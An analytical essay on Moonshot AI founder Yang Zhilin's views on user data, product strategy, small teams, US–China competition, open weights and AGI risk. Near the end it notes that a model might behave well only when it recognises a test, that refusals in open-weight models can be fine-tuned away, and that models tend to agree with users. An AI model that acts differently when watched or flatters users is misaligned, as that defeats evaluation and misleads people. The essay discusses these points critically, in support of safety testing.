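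Yang believed that user data would eventually improve AI more than better base models would. Internet companies had long relied on a "data flywheel", in which users' behaviour improves a service and the better service attracts more users. He thought the image generator Midjourney already worked this way but language models did not yet, because each new generation made much of the previous generation's user data less useful. He was sure this would change, particularly since data on what people prefer was scarce, and he warned that a company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI.

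There is little sign in Moonshot's own record that users have replaced the base model as the main source of progress. The company attributes K3's gains in efficiency to its architecture, data and training methods. Users play a much smaller role. Moonshot bases its internal tests of office work on problems that recur when people use its agents, which helps the company decide what to improve.

Cursor may be a better example of what Yang had in mind. Its users are programmers who accept or reject a model's suggestions, and it used Kimi as the base for further training. If user data does become decisive, companies like Cursor that own the application could get much of the benefit, with Moonshot as their supplier.

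The flywheel also depends on what people are willing to tell an AI. Yang thought the best measure of a product's long-term value was how much personal information users would put into it. Long context would then make that information useful. Users would need to trust the product first, so he wanted an AI engaging and human-like enough to become a friend they could tell anything. He did not think a company could win that trust with features plainly designed to extract information.

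This measure of success is worrying because it gives a company a reason to appear trustworthy whether or not it handles the information well. In the interview, Yang talked about winning trust but not about who could read the data or how users could delete it. He also expected advertising to be crucial to the business and thought that personal conversations would make the advertising much more efficient. This creates an obvious conflict of interest for a product that is supposed to be a friend who remembers everything.

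Some of the information also belongs to other people. Yang's favourite example of an unplanned use of Kimi was recruiters uploading 50 CVs at once and asking it to screen them. The recruiters may have trusted Kimi with the CVs without asking the applicants.

Another problem is dependence, which Yang partly recognised. He remarked that society would probably not accept assigning everyone a lifelong companion, which seemed to him somewhat against human nature. But even without emotional attachment, an assistant that holds years of someone's history is hard to leave, because a competitor's product would have to start from nothing. Open weights could in principle let people keep both the model and their history on their own machines, but this is unrealistic for K3 because Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips).

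### One consumer product

Moonshot at first tried to develop several products at once. In early 2024 Yang decided to keep only Kimi, after looking at the American market and the company's own experience. That November he told reporters that doing three projects at once would turn Moonshot into a big company and make it lose its advantages. This view fits his preference for small teams.

The decision also narrowed the view he had given Overseas Unicorn, that AI would have at least two main entry points for consumers, one useful and one entertaining. He thought then that Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, would be at least ten times as likely to reach the general public if it had a perfect multimodal model. By November, according to KrASIA, he was citing it as a product that had started with many users but was then hard to expand. He put ChatGPT's monthly users at more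 than 500 million and considered it already at least halfway to being a "super app".

Yang made user retention, the share of people who keep coming back, Kimi's main measure. He argued that retention depended directly on the model's abilities, so improving it was largely the same work as progressing towards AGI. This is partly true, but retention also rises when people form a habit or find it hard to move their history elsewhere. Outsiders could not check Kimi's retention because Yang gave no figure. A good part of Kimi's growth to 36 million monthly users had come from advertising.

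Sun reports that in 2025, with user growth slowing and competition for traffic fierce, Yang cut back large-scale paid promotion and returned the company's attention to its base model. AI Proem dates the retreat from consumer ambitions to late 2024. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, and its success with developers did more for the company's reputation abroad than the chat assistant had.

By the time it released K3, Moonshot was mainly selling tools for work. The K3 launch post focuses on coding, research and office tasks that an agent can carry out over many hours. Moonshot offers the model through the Kimi app, the desktop program Kimi Work, the coding tool Kimi Code, an interface for developers and a service for companies. These are no longer one product in the sense Yang meant in 2024, though all five run on the same model. His decision to concentrate the company's effort has lasted better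 than his decision to concentrate it on a consumer assistant, and Moonshot's business is now very different from the super app that Yang said everyone's relatives would use.

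## How did he see talent, competition with the United States and the risks of AGI?

Yang dropped Moonshot's other products partly to keep the team small. "Cutting down on projects is essentially about controlling team size," he told reporters in November 2024, in KrASIA's translation. He said that Moonshot had always had more chips per employee than the other major Chinese model start-ups, and that a large team would be deadly for innovation.

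### Learning, unlearning and small teams

In the Overseas Unicorn interview, Yang divided talent into experience and the ability to learn, and considered the second more important. This included being able to "unlearn", especially the lessons of past success. He said someone who had built YouTube from nothing might find AI products harder than other people would.

His reason was that the order of work had changed. An internet company first studied what users needed and then designed features for them. With AI, people often discover a product's uses after it is built, as happened with ChatGPT. He thought fixed job titles might make sense in about five years, but for the time being everyone had to do several kinds of work.

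According to AI Proem, he said on First Push that "even my views evolve daily". He also wanted colleagues "who believe AGI is the only thing worth doing in the next decade". These statements are somewhat in tension, since a belief that everyone in a company shares is especially hard to unlearn.

Yang did not think building AGI would take many people, partly because he expected models from about the GPT-6 generation onwards to improve themselves. In the meantime, Moonshot has grown from about 80 employees in early 2024 to just over 300 two years later.

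A high ratio of chips to staff lets each researcher run more experiments, and a small team spends less time on coordination. A team of 80 has 3,160 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 300 has 44,850. But Yang gave no figures for the ratio, and a company with a higher ratio can still have less computing power in total. A start-up with 300 staff and ten chips per person would have 3,000 chips, while a rival with 3,000 staff and five per person would have 15,000.

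Liu (2026), an independent writer, spent 100 hours inside Moonshot for the Chinese magazine *Renwu*. The company did not pay for or edit the article, but it asked Liu to "protect everyone", and Liu avoided questions that were likely to hurt people. The account is therefore probably kinder than a fully independent one.

The company Liu describes closely matches the one Yang wanted. Its employees are under 30 on average, and it has no departments, job titles or formal performance targets. Each of the five co-founders deals directly with 40 to 50 employees. More than half of the 30 employees Liu interviewed had changed responsibilities several times.

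Some of the stories also fit Yang's view of experience. One employee had seen at least three experienced people from big technology companies fail to settle in, and one of them left the industry. Another candidate, who had led nearly 1,000 people, joined even though a co-founder warned him that he would probably manage about two.

It is hard to tell from such cases whether people failed because they could not unlearn or because nobody helped them. A former employee told Liu that some mornings it was unclear what to do, and that nobody necessarily told you whether you were doing well. When Liu asked whether the system could survive growth to 3,000 people, most employees answered cautiously.

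Recruitment may be a bigger weakness. More than 100 people hired over the previous year came through friends or friends of friends, about 80% of the staff had attended elite Chinese universities, and all five co-founders had studied at Tsinghua. Hiring from similar circles makes trust easier but tends to bring in people who share the founders' assumptions, which is a risk for a company whose strategy depends on noticing when the consensus is wrong.

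### What AGI would cost, and who else might build it

Yang told Overseas Unicorn that AGI would cost on the order of ten billion dollars because models still had to grow by two or three orders of magnitude. He put GPT-4's training cost at tens of millions of dollars. Starting from $50 million, a hundredfold to thousandfold increase gives $5 billion to $50 billion, which is consistent with his figure.

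He expected to raise the money in stages. A company would have to earn part of it from each generation of models and spend it on the next. He thought companies might eventually charge for AGI by the task, as outsourcing firms do. He expected investors to provide the rest of the money if the models were good. He pointed out that Anthropic had received more resources soon after it released Claude, and concluded that the market was fair.

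Individual training runs have turned out to be fairly cheap. Willison quotes a CNBC report that K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of K2, cost $4.6 million to train, a figure CNBC could not verify. K2's pre-training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOPs. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would take about 2.1 million hours to do this, which would cost $4.2 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. So the reported figure is plausible for one final run, but it can hardly include salaries, failed experiments and the cost of serving users.

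Yang wanted Moonshot to combine OpenAI's technical idealism with the commercial philosophy of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He thought Moonshot could differ from OpenAI because important technical questions were still open. He described three layers. The first was next-token prediction and scaling, where every company would end up doing much the same and OpenAI led because it had invested for years. The second covered the unsolved problems of how to represent every kind of data and how to let a model improve without new human data. A company's answers to these problems would shape the third layer, which included long context, planning and agents.

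By the end of 2024 ByteDance was a direct competitor. When a reporter asked Yang about its assistant, Doubao, he declined to define Kimi against it. He said that competition did not create value and that Moonshot should do the right thing instead of trying to be different. This was sensible advice for a research team, but it described only part of the company. Liu reports that Moonshot was then spending tens of millions of yuan a month on advertising, and that a meeting about its holiday marketing on Christmas Eve 2024 lasted until about four in the morning.

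He changed his mind about whether rival models would end up alike. In the Overseas Unicorn interview, he expected the leading model to enjoy a large premium for about five years, but thought that in 50 years AGI would be as interchangeable as electricity. In January 2026, he instead contrasted models with electricity at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit organised by Tsinghua University and the model company Zhipu. According to the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), he said that electricity is the same in Shenzhen and Beijing, but that a chief executive, a designer and a musician produce different kinds of intelligence. Models would therefore develop their own "taste" rather than converge.

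Both statements could be true, since one is about the distant future. But Yang has a commercial reason to prefer the second, because companies that sell interchangeable products have to compete mainly on price.

### Would ideas matter more than computation?

At the November 2024 press session, a reporter asked whether the slowdown in pre-training would widen the gap between Chinese and American models. Yang replied that he had always thought the gap "relatively constant", and that the slowdown might even help China, because pre-training budgets that rose from $1 billion to $10 billion and then $100 billion in successive years might not be sustainable. With computation no longer the bottleneck, the ability to innovate would matter more, and he considered this an advantage for Moonshot.

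DeepSeek, another Chinese company, soon provided good evidence for his view. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. The first version of o1 had appeared about four months earlier. Moonshot published a reasoning model, k1.5, on the same day as R1, but it received far less attention. At Moonshot's annual meeting that spring, the recruitment team asked what to tell candidates who also had an offer from DeepSeek.

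Yet one of Moonshot's algorithm researchers told Liu that "in a way, DeepSeek saved us". R1 had shown that a little-known Chinese start-up could earn respect worldwide with a good model alone. Moonshot, which had insisted on keeping its models closed, then began releasing open-weight models too.

K2 Thinking followed in November 2025. In Moonshot's tests, it scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects, compared with 41.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real programming problems, it scored 71.3%, below GPT-5's 74.9% and the 77.2% of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At AGI-Next, Yang mentioned only the Humanity's Last Exam result and said Moonshot did better than American companies on the most important tests.

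Others at the summit were less confident. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) gives an abridged translation that includes the closing panel, moderated by Li Guangmi, founder of the firm behind Overseas Unicorn. Yang did not take part in the panel. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, had warned in his talk that the gap with the United States might still be widening. He said that most American models were closed, and that success with open ones could make Chinese developers feel better about their position than they should.

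Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much computation as China. American laboratories used much of theirs to research the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its computation to serve existing customers. This is a serious problem for Yang's argument, because researchers need computation to find out which ideas work. If an American laboratory has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and uses half of them for research while the Chinese laboratory uses a fifth, the American researchers have 25 times as much computation for their experiments.

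More efficient methods can make up for some of this gap in computation. Lin suggested that scarcity forces engineers to design algorithms and infrastructure together, while richer laboratories waste chips. If the gains Moonshot claims for its Muon optimizer (a factor of 2) and for K3 (about 2.5) are real and multiply, Moonshot needs a fifth of the computation it would otherwise use. That fivefold saving is still smaller than the tenfold difference at the bottom of Lin's range, and American laboratories find better methods too.

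Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Tencent, thought China's main physical bottleneck was making chips, especially the lithography machines that print their circuits. But he was more concerned that too few people in China were willing to take very risky research bets. Once somebody had shown that a method worked, Chinese teams could reproduce it quickly and often improve on it. If he is right, a world in which new ideas matter more would not favour China as clearly as Yang hoped.

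Moonshot is a partial exception. It developed a new design, Kimi Delta Attention, and Tang named Yang among the younger Chinese researchers who dared to take risks.

Lin put the probability that the leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years at 20%, and called that very optimistic. Yao thought the probability was "quite high". Wallstreetcn's summary attributes a ceiling of 20% to several of the speakers, but Lin is the only one who gives a number in ChinaTalk's translation.

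Moonshot has moved closer to the leading labs since then. When K3 appeared in July 2026, Platformer's *China has a new top model* called it very good but warned that it might be overhyped. The hype became easier to defend three months later, with K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. No earlier open-weight model had come so near the best closed ones, and K3.1 Pro cost half as much per token as Opus 5.5.

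That ranking is from October, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since. It also covers only publicly available models, so it doesn't show whether Tang is right to worry about what American companies have in their laboratories. Still, Yang's estimate of a constant gap has held up well, and for released models it now looks slightly too pessimistic.

His explanation has held up less well. K3 is about three times the size of K2, so Moonshot caught up partly by spending more on computation. Good ideas let a company with fewer chips stay close to the leaders, but there is little sign that they have made chips less important.

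### Control by a few, and open weights

Yang's most specific worry about AGI outside the Tencent interviews comes from First Push. According to AI Proem, he thought AGI could free people from having to work for money and let anyone direct a film or compose music. But he thought that if developers got it wrong, only a few people would control AI and the risks would rise. The article says he believed open source would help decentralise the technology, and personalised, open models could prevent a dystopia.

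All of this is paraphrase. The warning about control may well be a fair summary, but there are reasons to doubt the link to open source. Moonshot's models were still closed when Yang recorded the podcast, and AI Proem published its account a month after the company released K2's weights. Yang had also told Overseas Unicorn that the open image generator Stable Diffusion was in an awkward position because its users were too scattered for their data to improve it. It is safer to treat the argument for openness as the summariser's unless the recording confirms it.

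In 2026 he gave other reasons for publishing weights. At AGI-Next he said he hoped Chinese open models would become industry standards. According to Li (李), the title of his Zhongguancun speech in March described open-source AI as a way to explore the limits of intelligence faster. In June he said that no single technology company should define how people use AI. Of these reasons, this is the closest to the argument in AI Proem.

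Moonshot's licences have become stricter. Under K2's licence, very large commercial users only had to display the model's name. According to Willison, companies that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million over 12 months, counting their affiliates, need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they can use K3 commercially. Users can still choose who runs the model for them. Seven providers were offering K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day its weights came out, most at Moonshot's own price.

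### What he said about danger

The Overseas Unicorn interviewers came closest to the subject of risk when they asked whether Yang had considered how AGI would ultimately affect society. He was fairly certain that productivity would rise. He said that a piece of software at the time embodied the intelligence of perhaps 1,000 programmers and stayed fixed, but a future application might embody that of a million people and improve every day.

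He was less sure about the rest, but he thought training on so many languages would affect culture and values. He said fewer people might work for money, and people might spend more of their time in a "spiritual world", possibly a huge virtual one. The interviewers did not ask, and he did not say, how people would support themselves if their work lost its value.

His answer on explainability was just as narrow. He said that a sufficiently accurate model would not need to be explainable, and that a model's written reasoning could also count as an explanation. But researchers who study the inside of models also want to know why a model behaves well. A model might give correct answers in every test because it recognises tests, and then act differently elsewhere. Accuracy alone cannot rule this out, and written reasoning may leave out what produced an answer.

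In the Overseas Unicorn interview, nobody asked Yang about human extinction or the loss of control over AI, and he did not raise either subject. Neither appears in KrASIA's excerpts from the press session or in AI Proem's account of First Push, though both texts are edited. At the press session he said that it would be a great outcome if anyone achieved AGI. He was brushing aside a question about competition, so the remark may not be a considered view. Taken literally, it conflicts with the warning about control by a few, which implies that it matters a great deal who builds AGI.

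Near the end of a prepared talk at AGI-Next, Yang described asking Kimi about the possibility that AGI, or an AI far beyond human ability, might threaten humanity. He called the reply enlightening. It was that such an AI could raise the limits of civilisation and help with cancer, energy and social problems, and that development should continue despite the risks because stopping would mean giving up those higher limits.

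It is unclear whether some of these words are Yang's or Kimi's. In Wallstreetcn's English transcript, the line "my answer is that I would still choose to continue" sounds like Yang. ChinaTalk summarises the passage as a quotation from Kimi, which fits the context better. Either way, Yang agreed with it. He added that people should not stagnate out of fear, that all technological breakthroughs carry risks and that "we may manage the risks well". He ended by saying he hoped to keep improving Kimi up to K100 over the next ten to twenty years.

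This is a weak argument for going ahead. Kimi's reply adds no independent support, since Moonshot trained the model and language models tend to agree with their users. People have usually learned to manage new technologies by recovering from accidents, but humanity could not recover from a catastrophe that ended or permanently disempowered it. Developers also have options besides continuing or giving up, such as slowing down or testing a model for particular dangers before releasing it. Yang did not say which dangers Moonshot would test for or what result would make it stop.

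Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company took a concrete safety measure by cutting hacking data before releasing the model's weights. This makes more sense for an open model than relying on refusals, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Removing knowledge is harder to reverse, although a determined user could add the data back through fine-tuning. Removal also has limits in a model built to excel at programming, since many of the skills needed to find and fix a software flaw also help to exploit it.

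Moonshot's statement describes what it did to the model, but it is not a test result. A useful test would give K3 and K3.1 Pro the same hacking tasks, then repeat them after an attempt to restore the missing skills. Outside researchers have been able to run this test since early November, when the company put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). If they find a serious problem, Moonshot can correct its own service but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.
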